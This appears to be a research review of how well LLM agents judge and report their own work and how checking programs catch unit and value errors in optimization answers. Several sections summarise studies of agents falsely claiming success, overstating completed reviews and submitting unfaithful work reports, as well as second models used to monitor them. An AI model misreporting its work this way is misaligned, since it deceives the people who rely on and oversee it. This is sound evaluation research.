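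Park and Choi also changed their definition of an error. Their draft plan counted only accepted changes that left the number of sign-ups the same. By that definition, all three judges had an error rate of zero, because every unhelpful change that the agent or the stronger model accepted had reduced sign-ups. It makes sense to count harmful changes as errors too, since they are worse than changes with no effect. But Park and Choi had not formally frozen the plan before they collected the data, so the result is weaker evidence than a test with a fixed definition. They disclose the change and report the results under both definitions.

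The error rates also depend on the simulator's formula. If it had rewarded endorsements, some of the harmful changes would have been improvements, and the agent would have looked like a better judge. Park and Choi defend the formula by citing real website experiments. By some reports, about two-thirds of the ideas that experts found plausible in those experiments failed to help or did harm. These results make it plausible that an agent would often be wrong about a real site, but they don't support the specific figures of 56% and 44%.

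Sign-ups on a real site would also be harder to measure, because they vary by chance and may arrive days after a change. A loop that keeps every change followed by an increase would sometimes keep a harmful change and reject a helpful one.

The idea for the experiment came from a web service that an agent loop had run for about six weeks. The loop judged 57 of its 61 rounds and accepted all 57, while visits, sign-ups and payments stayed flat or at zero. This is weaker evidence of misjudgment than it may seem, because the loop's rule was to accept a round if it produced a new analysis, whether or not it attracted customers.

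### A freight network where the model judged well

*LLM-Guided Transportation Hub Capacity Planning with Textual Business Inputs* (Liu and Dong, 2026) describes a loop in which a model's own decisions worked fairly well. Liu and Dong asked Claude Sonnet 4, an older Anthropic model, how much capacity a freight company should lease at each of 13 hubs in Florida, Georgia and South Carolina. The company pays penalties when freight exceeds the leased capacity, but wastes money if it leases too much. Its cost data were out of date, but 15 short texts described what had changed, such as new environmental rules that had raised the operating costs of a hub near Savannah roughly ninefold.

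In each of the loop's 20 rounds, the model proposed a capacity for every hub, and a program calculated how the freight would flow and how full each hub would be. The model then kept or discarded the plan. It was supposed to keep a plan that respected its most confident conclusions from the texts and left no hub badly overloaded or underused. Liu and Dong calculated the true cost of each plan afterwards, with all 15 changes included, and never showed it to the model.

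| Plan | True cost | Above the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| Solver with outdated data | $109.0 million | 11.0% |
| Model's final choice, from round 16 | $101.0 million | 2.8% |
| Discarded by the model in round 19 | $100.2 million | 2.0% |
| Optimum | $98.2 million | 0% |

The model's first plan cost 8.5% more than the optimum, and the plans it kept reduced that gap to 2.8%. Its final plan matched the optimal capacity at 12 of the 13 hubs. Its decisions about which plans to keep mostly agreed with the true costs, but in round 19 it discarded a plan that was $0.8 million cheaper than the one it kept.

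The model probably did better than the judges of the sign-up page because it could tell from the texts how much the changes mattered. Liu and Dong describe the texts as giving only the direction and approximate size of each change, but the sizes were nearly exact. "Roughly ninefold" stood for a multiplier of 9, and a cut of "about 70%" for a multiplier of 0.3. The model used these figures in its calculations. For one Florida hub whose costs had risen sevenfold, it calculated that the smallest lease would cost $609,000 × 7 = $4.26 million and save only $3.09 million in penalties. It leased nothing there, which was the optimal choice.

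The study doesn't show how much the keep-or-discard decisions contributed, because Liu and Dong report only one run of the main task and don't compare it with a loop that kept every plan or one that used the true cost. Part of the improvement over the solver came from reading the texts. A person could have entered the stated multipliers into the solver, as the researchers did to find the optimum.

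It is also unclear whether the model saw the routing program's cost figures. Liu and Dong write in one place that they withheld them, and in another that the program printed them and the model was instructed to ignore them. The figures used the outdated prices, so they would have misled the model about some hubs but might have helped it with others.

### How often are claims of completion false?

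Larger studies have tested whether agents correctly report finishing a task. In the AppWorld benchmark, agents use simulated apps for email, shopping, payments and music. Some agents end by recording either "success" or "fail" in a database, and a program checks whether they completed the task. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 1,879 failed runs in which the agent had recorded a status. The agent had recorded "success" in 1,425 of them (75.8%).

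These are clear cases of false success because nobody had to interpret the agent's wording. But the models, which included GPT-4o and Llama 3, were old, and the figure covers only two of the four agent designs. Advani left out the other two because they recorded success whenever they finished, whatever the outcome.

The 76% figure is the share of failures that agents reported as successes, not the share of success claims that were false. If an agent completes 90 of 100 tasks and claims success on those and on eight of the ten it fails, it misreports 80% of its failures, but only 8 of its 98 success claims (8%) are false. The second rate matters more for a loop, because the loop acts on the claims.

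*CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports enough detail to calculate both rates. AI agents wrote programs to control a simulated two-armed robot in 25 tasks, such as stacking objects or passing one from hand to hand. The agents could end an attempt by stating whether they had succeeded. A hidden verifier then checked what had happened. Across nine combinations of model and software, 184 of 675 attempts succeeded. The table covers three of the combinations, with 75 attempts each.

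| Agent | Success claims | Correct | Failure claims | Correct | No claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra with Codex CLI | 57 | 54 (95%) | 15 | 14 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5 with the benchmark's software | 49 | 36 (73%) | 14 | 14 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 5 with Claude Code | 41 | 30 (73%) | 13 | 12 | 21 |

When these agents reported failure, they were right 40 times out of 42. Their claims of success were less reliable, especially those from Opus 5, about one in four of which were false. A loop could therefore discard work with little risk when an agent says it has failed, but would need to check work that an agent says has succeeded.

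GPT-6 Astra's success claims were more reliable partly because it succeeded more often, on 55 of its 75 attempts. It also seems to have been better at recognizing failure, claiming success on 3 of its 20 failed attempts (15%), compared with 13 of 38 (34%) and 11 of 41 (27%) for the two versions of Opus 5. Attempts that ended without a claim don't show poor judgment, because in each one the agent had reached a limit on time or on the number of actions.

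### When a website reports a success that did not happen

An agent can also make a false claim because it trusted a misleading message. In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026) altered websites in ways that a careful user could notice and work around. They compared six agents on 519 tasks with and without the alterations, and judged each run by the data stored on the website's server.

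The alterations lowered the share of completed tasks by an average of 22.9 percentage points. Of the runs on altered sites that an agent declared finished, between 54% and 85% had failed, depending on the model. (An agent could declare a run finished without claiming success, so not all of these were false claims.)

In one group of tests, the website confirmed a change without saving it, and 70% of these runs failed. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, submitted a return request, received a false confirmation and stopped without checking the order's status, which would have revealed the problem.

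These tasks were designed to be difficult, so the failure rates don't apply to ordinary browsing. People also did worse on the altered sites, but their first-attempt success rate fell by only 10.0 points on a subset of 140 tasks.

### What do agents get wrong in their reports?

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports from real programming sessions against records of what the agents had done. In 162 reports (37%), at least one claim was false or went beyond the evidence. The share of individual claims with this problem would be lower, since most reports contain many claims.

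They also analyzed 339 claims that a user had challenged and the agent had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. In 69% of these, the agent overstated what its work achieved. One agent passed 225 tests but uploaded its changes to the wrong place and reported "Done". The changes reached the right place only after the user questioned the report.

Of the 339 claims, 11 (3%) misstated a quantity. In one, an agent added four items to a list of six and reported that the list now had 14. This low share is weak evidence that numbers in reports are usually right, because the sample contains only errors that a user noticed, and a wrong number can be harder to notice than a program that doesn't run. Programming reports may also contain fewer calculated values than answers to optimization problems do.

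In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested an easily checked claim, that an agent had looked at every file it was asked to review. Twelve models made 1,140 attempts at five review tasks. In 774 attempts (68%), the agent saw none of the distinctive content of at least one file. It claimed a complete review in 409 of these attempts (53%), did not mention the gap in 213 and disclosed it in 152.

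Agents saw part of every file in only 366 attempts. Even if they claimed a complete review in all 366, more than half of all claims of a complete review would have been false. Agents missed 58% of the faults that the researchers had planted in the files when they made a false claim, compared with 32% when they covered every file. However, Smyth and colleagues deliberately made the tasks demanding because simpler sets of files did not reliably produce false claims. Their figures would probably be too high for shorter reviews.

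### Can a second model catch false claims?

How well a second model checks an agent's claims seems to depend on whether it compares them with the records. Advani asked five models to find false claims of success in customer-service conversations from another benchmark, tau2-bench. The score was the chance that a model would find a random false claim more suspicious than a random true one, so guessing would score 0.5. No combination of model and instructions scored above 0.65, and giving the models the full task requirements did not help. The models tended to believe agents that sounded confident, regardless of what had happened.

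Yang and colleagues got much better results from GPT-6 Astra. When they asked it to find unfaithful claims, it found 60% of them. When they told it to compare each claim with the agent's records, it found 87%, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The two studies used different models and data, so the instructions may not be the main reason for the gap between their results. Yang and colleagues also scored the model against their own labels, and it may share some of their mistakes.

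An independent check may also discourage agents from making false claims. In the airline and retail conversations that Advani studied, agents claimed success in just under half of their failures, compared with 3% in the telecom conversations, where the simulated customer could also check the result. But telecom was the only set of tasks with such a check, and it may have differed in other ways.

### What do yes-or-no claims reveal about reported values?

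The rates in these studies can't be converted into a rate of wrong objective values, because a model can report a wrong value and still judge correctly whether it met the goal, or the reverse. Suppose an investor wants a return of 0.11, and a model reports 0.10 for a portfolio that returns 0.09. The reported value is 11% too high, but the model would be right to conclude that the portfolio misses the target. Another model might calculate 0.09 correctly and still report that the portfolio meets the target.

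The agent that edited the sign-up page also had no way to know the number of sign-ups, whereas a model that reports the cost of its own delivery plan has the plan and the prices. The 56% and 44% error rates for the sign-up page therefore don't predict how often that model will misreport the cost.

Three models appear in both Advani's customer-service data and ConstraintBench. In Advani's data, GPT-5.2 claimed success in 13% of its failures and Claude Opus 4.5 in roughly 30 to 35%, yet in ConstraintBench each misreported the objective value on 24 of 200 tasks. Gemini 3 Pro did worse on both measures, claiming success in about 40 to 50% of its failures and misreporting 34 values. Three models are too few to establish or rule out a connection, but the equal counts for GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 are a reason not to assume that a model that is honest about unfinished work will also report numbers accurately.

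The studies justify some caution about a model's comments on its own numbers. If a model says that it has checked a total or that its plan meets every requirement, it is making a claim about its own work, and agents often make such claims falsely. An admission that the calculation may be wrong deserves more weight, because the robot agents rarely reported failure when they had succeeded.

In the three robot configurations, the agents falsely claimed success 27 times and falsely claimed failure only twice. It is less clear whether errors in objective values also tend to make the model look better. They might, although there is no obvious reason why simple arithmetic or unit mistakes would. Tso and colleagues could test this with their existing data by counting how many of the 150 wrong values made a plan look better than it was.

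## Can the checking program get units wrong too?

Yes, a checking program can reject a correct value because the model wrote it in an unexpected form, or accept a wrong value because the program ignores differences of scale. Either mistake can badly distort an error rate. In one test, the same answers scored 1.7% or 98.8%, depending on whether the program could read "× 10⁴".

### Correct values that a program rejects

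The 1.7% comes from Atta-Duncan, whose experiment also included 1,000 problems with volumes in scientific notation, such as 8.23 × 10³ liters. The models often answered in the same style, for example "1.494 x 10^4 liters". The checking program accepted 14,940 and the computer notation 1.494e4, but not the form with a multiplication sign. The prompt had asked for a number and a unit without listing the permitted forms. Atta-Duncan then converted the notation, removed formatting such as bold type, and reran the program.

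| System | Correct at first | Correct after conversion |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 34.7% | 98.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, more compressed | 14.5% | 90.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, less compressed | 22.6% | 88.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.7% | 98.8% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 0.5% | 99.6% |

Mistral Small 4 went from last place to first. Most of the remaining failures of the two larger Qwen systems were replies that hit the length limit. The conversion did not hide real unit errors, since Mistral's score on the problems with smaller units stayed at 69.9%.

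Other answer checkers have similar blind spots. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, tested four configurations of programs that grade math answers. Developers also use such programs in reinforcement learning to reward a model for each answer the program accepts. Xin rewrote 4,990 correct answers without changing their meaning, so every rejection of a rewritten answer was a mistake by the program or a form it did not support. The table shows how often three of the configurations rejected correct answers. The first two are settings of the same software library, one for plain expressions and one for LaTeX, a notation for typesetting mathematics. A dash means Xin gives no comparable rate.

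| What differed in the correct answer | Plain expressions | LaTeX | Text normalizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spaces or punctuation | 50.0% | 37.2% | 4.4% |
| Math markup | 48.8% | – | 2.1% |
| Form of a square root | – | 0.2% | 35.1% |
| Fraction or decimal | 19.1% | – | 25.4% |
| Form of a set | – | 37.5% | – |
| Scientific notation | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Percent sign | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Unit after the number | 50% | 0% | 0% |

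Xin counts the last three rows as differences in design, because a checker may not be meant to support those forms. The percent row covers only 20 answers. The two settings of the same library gave different verdicts on 49.9% of all pairs, and a full stop at the end of an answer could change the verdict. The fourth configuration gave no verdict on about 13% of the answers but accepted every correct answer it judged.

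A rejection rate of 0% for answers with units is weak evidence that the checking program handles units correctly. A program that deletes every unit would also pass this test, but it would accept "36.3 centimeters" for 36.3 meters.

Models use some of these forms more often than others, so Xin's rates don't show how many real answers a checker would reject. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) gives a better idea for math problems because it used real answers from a DeepSeek model. Three rule-based checkers rejected between 5% and 22% of the correct answers, depending on the checker and the set of problems, and accepted almost no wrong ones. GPT-4o decided which answers were correct, so its mistakes may affect these figures.

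A benchmark can also cause confusion between percentages and decimals. *ELT-Bench-Verified* (Zanoli, Giovannini and colleagues, 2026) audited a test in which AI agents combine data from several sources into new tables. One task required a column with "The GNP growth rate of the country." The agent gave Aruba's rate as 0.0441, but the reference table had 4.41. All 178 of the agent's values in the column were exactly one hundredth of the reference values, and the checker marked the whole column wrong.

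Zanoli and colleagues attributed 156 of the 660 column failures in this test (23.6%) to a checker that was too strict about form, including true/false values, empty cells and row order. Correcting the comparison raised the number of tables that passed from 46 to 61 out of 203, with no change to the agent's work. Three engineers reviewed 20 of the newly accepted columns without knowing either verdict, and their majority judgment matched the new verdict every time.

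The growth-rate column is a convincing case because the same factor appears 178 times. A single objective value can't show such a pattern, so if a model reports 10.57 and the program calculates 0.1057, the model may have used percentages consistently or made a mistake that happens to be the same size. Even a harmless choice of convention can cause errors later, since a program that expects percentages would read 0.0441 as growth of 0.04% rather than 4.41%.

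### Wrong values that a program accepts

A developer who has seen many false rejections may make the comparison more tolerant. *FINLFQA* (Long, Hu and colleagues, 2025) did this for long answers to questions about company reports. Its program extracts every number from the model's answer and the reference answer, then looks for matches within 1%. It also applies the scale factors 100, 1,000, 1,000,000, 0.01, 0.001 and 0.000001, so that 3 million, 3,000 thousands and 3,000,000 count as equal.

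As Long and colleagues describe it, the rule does not require the factor to agree with a unit in the text, so 105.7 matches 0.1057 (0.1057 × 1,000 = 105.7). Tso and colleagues gave this mismatch as their example of Gemini's errors in ConstraintBench, but the rule would count it as correct.

The paper also does not specify whether the program scales only one of the two numbers or both. If it scales both, it can combine two factors. For example, a reported 10,570 multiplied by 0.01 and a true 0.1057 multiplied by 1,000 both equal 105.7. The table shows the result for several reports of a true return of 0.1057.

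| Reported value | Scale factor | One number scaled | Both numbers scaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.57 | 100 | Match | Match |
| 105.7 | 1,000 | Match | Match |
| 1,057 | 10,000 | No match | Match |
| 10,570 | 100,000 | No match | Match |
| 0.243 | 2.3 | No match | No match |

The rule still catches an ordinary miscalculation such as 0.243, but misses larger errors of scale. That may be a reasonable compromise for long texts, where "million" can be several words away from its number. But when Long and colleagues examine answers by hand, they list mismatched units among the models' errors, so their automatic score can accept some answers that they would call wrong. They also have GPT-4o rate the numerical correctness of each answer, which could catch some of these cases.

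Some scripts that grade math answers use a narrower version of the rule and accept the reference value, 100 times that value or a hundredth of it. A grader's instructions can also make it ignore units. In *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a test of data analysis, a language model compares answers under instructions to ignore differences in currency symbols and percent signs. The same instructions count 0.12 as wrong when the reference is 0.125. A grader that followed both instructions would reject an error of 4% but accept "0.1057%" when the reference is 0.1057, an error of a factor of 100.

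A program can accept different units without accepting errors of scale if it converts only from the unit the model wrote. Atta-Duncan's program works this way. For the carpenter's boards, it would accept "3630 centimeters" as equal to 36.3 meters, but it rejects Mistral's "3630 meters". It also divides a number by 100 if a percent sign follows it. The method needs a unit in the answer, so it can't help when the model writes only "105.7".

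### Grading the unit and the number separately

Ma, Lin and Parameswaran (2026) use a much stricter rule for questions about financial documents in *Robust Hierarchical Structures for Agentic Document Analysis*. They instruct a language model to score the unit and the number separately. The number counts for 60% of the total, the unit for 25%, a single clear answer for 10% and freedom from contradictions for 5%. If the question calls for a percentage and the answer has neither a percent sign nor the word "percent", the unit is ambiguous and scores zero. A wrong or ambiguous unit also sets the number's score to zero.

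Suppose a question asks for a return as a percentage and the correct answer is 10.57%. If each answer is otherwise clear and consistent, the scores are:

| Answer | Unit | Number | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.57% | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 105.7% | 1 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 10.57 | 0 | 0 | 0.15 |
| 0.1057 | 0 | 0 | 0.15 |

Under this rule, 0.1057 can't pass as a correct percentage, but "10.57", which most readers would understand from the question, oddly scores less than "105.7%", which is ten times too high. The rule also rejects a correct amount in billions of dollars if the question asked for millions, unless the answer converts it. This strictness makes sense for a financial report that another program will read, but in a test of how well a model calculates, it would count many correct calculations as failures.

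The separate scores are more useful than the total because they show that "105.7%" has the wrong number, while "10.57" has only an unclear unit. A checker that returns just "right" or "wrong" loses this distinction.

### Why a valid format is not enough

Many developers require the model to answer in a fixed format, described by a schema that lists each field and its type. This removes most of the problems that spaces, punctuation and markup cause when a program reads the answer. But a schema that specifies only a number accepts 0.1057, 10.57 and 105.7 alike.

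Several studies have found that models can produce output in a valid format that still contains wrong values. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) found that nearly all the models it tested could produce valid JSON, but the best results had only 83.0% of the values right for text sources, 67.2% for images and 23.7% for audio. These models were extracting information, not calculating an objective, so the percentages don't carry over to optimization problems.

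Enforcing the format doesn't necessarily make the content better. *When JSON Is Not Enough* (2026) compared ordering agents that were asked for a format with agents that had to follow a schema. Across the four models, requiring the schema changed the share of orders with the correct meaning by between −1.7 and +4.3 percentage points. For one model, Llama-3.1-8B, the share of orders wrongly accepted in an unsafe way fell from 13.3% to 8.3%. The paper recommends never carrying out a transaction just because its format is valid, and having a separate program check the content first.

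With small models, a strict schema can hide errors. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) found that enforcing a schema produced more valid outputs but shifted errors toward wrong answers in the right format. Retrying after a formatting failure doesn't catch these errors.

### A better field for the objective value

A schema can do more than ask for a number. *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (2026) prints one in which the field for an identifier has a description, an example ("manchester_united") and a pattern that the text must match. The same approach works for an objective value. For the investor who divides $100,000 among three funds, the field could look like this:

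| Part of the definition | Content |
|---|---|
| Name | expected_annual_return |
| Meaning | Expected return of the whole portfolio in one year, divided by the capital invested. Do not give the profit in dollars. |
| Unit | Decimal fraction, where 0.01 means 1% |
| Permitted range | 0.02 to 0.10 |
| Example | 0.045 for a return of 4.5% |

The description makes clear that "return" does not mean an amount of money. The range comes from the problem's data, since no mixture of the funds can return less than the worst fund or more than the best. If the true return were 0.068, the program would reject 6.8 (a percentage), 68 (parts per thousand) and 6,800 (dollars).

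If a range has positive limits L and U, checking against it catches every error by more than a factor of U/L. Suppose a model reports k times the true value v. Since v is at least L, the reported value is at least kL, which is above U whenever k is greater than U/L. The same argument works for values that are too low. Here U/L is 0.10/0.02 = 5, so the check catches every error by more than a factor of five. It can miss smaller errors, such as a return of 0.04 reported as 0.08.

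Ranges that include zero are much weaker checks on units. If a fund could lose 20% or gain 50%, the range would have to run from −0.20 to 0.50, and any return between −0.2% and 0.5% would pass even if reported as a percentage. For costs, the problem often supplies a useful lower limit. In the parts-center task, a contract requires the group to keep GearPoint Central open at a fixed cost of $42,000, so a reported total of 48 (meaning $48,000) can't be right. But a plan that broke the contract and closed the center might cost less than $42,000. A value outside the range therefore means something is wrong, but the model may still have reported its plan's cost correctly.

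A separate field for the unit can help if it lets the model choose between several units. If "decimal" is the only permitted entry, the model has to write it even when its number is a percentage. If the model can choose between "decimal", "percent" and "US dollars", the program can detect a mismatch or convert the value. Ma and colleagues' grader has such a field, with options including percentages, ratios, and millions or billions of dollars. The model can still choose the wrong label, as Mistral did when it labeled centimeters as meters, so the range is still necessary.

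When a value fails the check, the program can ask the model to try again. This is sensible for someone who only wants a usable answer, but anyone measuring discrepancies should also keep the first value, because a successful retry would otherwise erase the error from the data. When retrying, the model might also just move the decimal point until the number fits the range.

### How to read a published discrepancy rate

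A discrepancy rate depends on both the model and the checker. To interpret it, a reader needs to know which number formats the checker could read, whether it converted units, and how large a difference it allowed. Xin recommends that researchers also name the checker, its version and its settings, since the same library can give very different results under different settings.

How the checker treats units could change the ConstraintBench result considerably. At most 64 of the 150 discrepancies were errors by a factor of ten or more. If all 64 were off by an exact power of ten and the checker had accepted them, the discrepancy rate would have fallen from 12.5% to 7.2%, although the models' reports would have been no more accurate. With only three such errors, the rate would still have been about 12.3%.

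The tolerance matters most when many errors are small. Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026) graded the same answers with tolerances of 5%, 10% and 20% in *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*. Going from 5% to 20% raised the six models' accuracy by only 1.9 to 3.4 percentage points, so most of the wrong answers were far off. In ConstraintBench, by contrast, a tolerance of 5% would have hidden at least half of o4-mini's discrepancies.

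A serious mistake can change a numerical result only slightly. *MedPhysBench* (2026) tested how well a checker with a tolerance could detect 97 typical mistakes in medical-physics calculations. When a mistake's median effect was at least twice the tolerance, the checker rejected the result in 71% to 100% of cases. When the effect was smaller than the tolerance, it rejected the result in at most 48%. It never detected that a calculation had left out either of two correction factors for calibrating a radiation beam.

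A percentage tolerance also works poorly for counts. One of Xin's checkers allowed a 0.01% difference, so it accepted 10,001 for 10,000. That difference hardly matters for a cost in dollars, but an order for 10,001 parts is wrong if the correct number is 10,000.

Researchers could avoid much of this uncertainty by publishing the reported value, its stated unit and the recomputed value for every answer. Readers could then apply their own tolerance and check whether each discrepancy disappears when they convert the stated unit or only when they guess a unit. If that is too much data, researchers could publish separate counts of unreadable answers, unclear units and wrong numbers, which would be far more informative than a single rate.

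## What does independent recomputation require, and where does it fall short?

Independent recomputation requires the solution, the problem's original data and a correct formula for the objective. With these, a program can calculate the true value without relying on the one a language model reports. Recomputation falls short when the formula doesn't match the task, when the objective has to be measured instead of calculated, or when the objective leaves out something important.

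### The procedure

A loop that selects solutions by their true value would do the following:

1. Read only the decision variables from the model's answer.
2. Check them against every constraint, and reject the solution if it breaks one.
3. Calculate the objective from the original data, in fixed units.
4. Use only this value to rank, accept or discard the solution.

The verifier in ConstraintBench carries out the first three steps.

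Recomputation must use data from the original source because a model can misquote them. Suppose a model puts half of an investor's money into large companies, which return 6%, and half into emerging markets, which return 10%. If the model misstates the emerging-market return as 12%, it reports an overall return of 0.09. A program that reads the returns from the model's answer also gets 0.09 and misses the error, while a program that uses the investor's own figures gets 0.08.

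Using one unit for all costs keeps the recomputation program from making the unit errors it is supposed to catch. If a company lists fixed costs in thousands of dollars and delivery costs in dollars, a plan with a fixed cost of 42 and a delivery cost of 468 costs $42,468, not $510. The program should convert all costs to dollars when it loads the data.

The model's reported value is still worth keeping, even though the recomputed value is now used instead, because a disagreement between the two can reveal a mistake in the model's arithmetic or in the checking program.

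### Two alarms for the reported value

One quick way to detect an error is to check whether the reported value is better than a proven bound, which no feasible solution can beat. The optimum is the tightest such bound. If finding it would take too long, a solver can often calculate a looser bound by dropping a constraint, such as the requirement that the number of trucks be whole.

This alarm catches smaller overstatements when the solution is closer to optimal. In a maximization problem with positive values, a solution with optimality gap g has a true value of (1 − g) × f*, where f* is the optimum. A report of k times the true value therefore exceeds the optimum only if k is greater than 1/(1 − g). The median feasible portfolio in ConstraintBench had a gap of 1.11%, so the alarm would catch any overstatement above about 1.1%. For a portfolio that earns half the best return, it would miss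 any overstatement up to double the true value.

The other alarm, for likely unit errors, goes off when the base-10 logarithm of the scale factor, c/t, is within 0.01 of a nonzero whole number, so the scale factor is within about 2% of 10, 100, 0.1 or another power of ten. The table applies both alarms to the original investor's problem, where the optimum is 0.08.

| True return | Reported return | Better than the optimum? | Near a power of ten? |
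|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 8 | Alarm | Alarm |
| 0.08 | 0.183 | Alarm | No alarm |
| 0.08 | 0.0008 | No alarm | Alarm |
| 0.04 | 0.08 | No alarm | No alarm |
| 0.10 (breaks the 50% limit) | 0.10 | Alarm | No alarm |

Comparing the reported and recomputed values directly would catch the first four errors, including the one that both alarms miss. The bound is most useful when nobody has recomputed the value, because it needs only the reported number. The power-of-ten alarm needs the recomputed value, so it can't find any errors that the direct comparison would miss, but it shows a developer where to look.

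It also misses unit errors whose factor is not a power of ten, such as using minutes instead of hours. A unit error that affects only part of a sum is even harder to recognize. If a plan has $42,000 in fixed costs and $468 in delivery costs, and a model adds the delivery costs in cents, it reports 88,800. That is 2.09 times the true cost, a ratio that doesn't look like a unit error.

### When the formula is wrong or ambiguous

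A recomputed value is reliable only if the formula behind it is correct. In ConstraintBench, Tso and colleagues used the same mathematical formulation for the verifier and for the solver that found the optimum. This keeps the two values comparable, but a mistake in the formulation would affect both, so comparing them would not reveal it.

If the formula for the parts-center task had left out the cost per unit, the solver would have minimized only fixed costs, and the verifier would have calculated only those costs. The verifier would then have marked a model wrong for correctly reporting $42,468 for its plan, and accepted $42,000 from a model that forgot the same cost. Nothing suggests that this happened, but the benchmark's own comparison could not have revealed it.

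In the tasks that Tso and colleagues made, the English description may not match the formula. A language-model agent wrote each business scenario, and Gurobi then proved that the resulting mathematical problem had an optimal solution. That proof doesn't show that the description and the formula mean the same thing.

In the project-planning tasks, the models broke constraints 1,412 times, mostly by allowing too little time for a job, and this error appeared in every model and nearly every task. Tso and colleagues conclude that the models misunderstood how durations work, but the models and the verifier may instead have counted periods differently. A three-period job that starts in period 1 ends in period 3 if both the first and last periods count, but in period 4 if the finish is the start plus the duration. A verifier that used the second convention would reject a schedule that used the first,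 and the model might also report a shorter project. The published results don't show which explanation is right.

A developer can catch some of these problems by calculating the values of a few small plans by hand, or by having a second person write the formula from the task description without seeing the first version. If several models report the same value but the checking program computes a different one, the program is worth checking for errors.

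### Why a matching value does not prove a formulation correct

A common test of a solver formulation written by a language model is whether the solver finds the known optimal value. In the OptArgus paper, Li and colleagues call such a match only "instance-level evidence", because a formulation can give the right value for one set of data and still describe a different problem.

Their examples include a rule of "exactly two" that became "at most two", and a variable that should have been a whole number but could take fractions. Either mistake goes unnoticed if the best solution still satisfies the original rule. They distinguish 83 types of error, 16 of which occur when a correct formulation is turned into code.

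Changing the data can expose a missing constraint. With the original returns, a formulation that omits a 60% limit on large companies still gives the investor's correct optimum of 0.08. If the expected return on emerging markets falls to 5%, the same formulation puts everything into large companies and gives 0.06. The correct answer is 0.056, with 60% in large companies and 40% in emerging markets.

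### Testing a formulation by changing its data

Li and Hai (2026), in *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models*, turn this idea into a set of tests that need no known answer. Each number in a problem description has a role, such as a cost, a capacity or a requirement, and optimization theory determines how the best value must respond when a number with that role changes. The tests change the numbers, solve the problem again and check for a response that the theory rules out.

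For example, raising the investor's limit on emerging markets from 50% to 60% can't lower the best return, because every portfolio that was allowed before is still allowed. Raising an activity's cost far enough must give the same result as removing the activity. And if two activities are subject to the same rules, swapping their data must not change the best value.

Li and Hai prove that a correct formulation passes all the tests, apart from limits on how extreme a price the software tries. In their experiments, the tests flagged none of 326 correct formulations. An earlier method flagged 54.9% of them because it treated a formulation as suspicious if an extreme change to a capacity moved the best value by less than 5%. That rule wrongly flags a correct formulation when the capacity doesn't affect the best value. For instance, a limit on the bond fund has no effect if the best portfolio contains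 no bonds.

Li and Hai measured how many mistakes the tests catch by putting single errors into correct formulations. The table shows the detection rates for six kinds of error, with and without a correct formulation available for setting up the tests.

| Error | Caught with a correct formulation available | Caught without one |
|---|---|---|
| Minimizing instead of maximizing, or the reverse | 100% | 100% |
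| Constraint in the wrong direction | 73.3% | 49.6% |
| Missing term in the objective | 44.2% | 19.9% |
| Missing constraint | 42.9% | 0% |
| One number multiplied by 10 | 38.8% | 38.5% |
| Whole objective multiplied by 2 | 0% | 0% |

Of the faulty formulations, 1,321 still gave the correct optimal value, so comparing values could not have exposed them. With a correct formulation available for setup, the tests caught 40.4% of these.

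The last two rows concern errors of scale. Suppose a program multiplies the return on large companies by ten, so that 6% becomes 60%. It puts all the money there and gives a best return of 0.60. Bonds and large companies are subject to the same rules, so swapping their returns of 2% and 6% should not change the best return. A correct program gives 0.08 both times. The faulty program now uses 20% for large companies and gives 0.20, and this change from 0.60 proves there is an error. Without a second fund subject to the same rules, the error would usually go unnoticed, because raising any one return would still raise the best value as expected.

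If the program multiplies every return by 100, it gives 8 before and after the swap. Li and Hai prove that no test of this kind can detect such an error. They call it harmless because the best portfolio stays the same, but the program would still report the wrong value.

In practice, a language model also has to identify the role of each number, and the guarantee against false alarms holds only if those roles are right. On one set of problems, Li and Hai ran the tests on formulations by a small Qwen model and flagged 155 of the 562 that had the correct optimal value. They examined all 155 and traced 76.8% of the flags to mislabeled roles or names. The other 23.2% of the flagged formulations did misrepresent the problem.

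Language models can also check formulations directly. In the same study, five votes by DeepSeek-V4-flash caught 93.2% of a sample of faulty formulations but wrongly flagged 11.7% of the correct ones. The tests caught 47.7% and flagged no correct ones. *Opt-Verifier* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to translate a formulation back into ordinary language and look for impossible results, such as more water leaving a reservoir than entering it. The system solved 64.3% of the problems in five benchmarks, compared with 50.6% for the best earlier prompting method tested. But it does not prove that a formulation is right or wrong.

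### Comparing a formulation with a trusted one

If a correct formulation already exists, a program can compare a new one with it directly. *ModelEquivBench* (Zhu and Xu, 2026) separately tests whether two formulations allow the same solutions, rank them in the same order, and have the same optimal value and the same best solutions. Each definite answer comes with evidence, called a certificate, that another program can check using exact fractions. If the system can't prove an answer, it reports "unknown".

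This comparison can detect a program that gives every return as a percentage, because its optimum is 8 instead of 0.08. It can also detect the missing 60% limit without changing any data, by finding a portfolio that one formulation allows and the other forbids.

Zhu and Xu tested three language models on 173 problems, each worded in two ways.

| Result, out of 346 attempts | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Qwen3.5-397B-A17B |
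|---|---|---|---|
| Code produced a usable formulation | 334 | 156 | 196 |
| Usable but provably wrong in some respect | 49 | 35 | 25 |
| Same feasible solutions, but rejected by a structural comparison | 25 | 8 | 18 |

The second row shows that code can run and still solve the wrong problem. In the last row, a program made the opposite mistake. It compared pairs of formulations by their structure and rejected some pairs that allowed exactly the same solutions.

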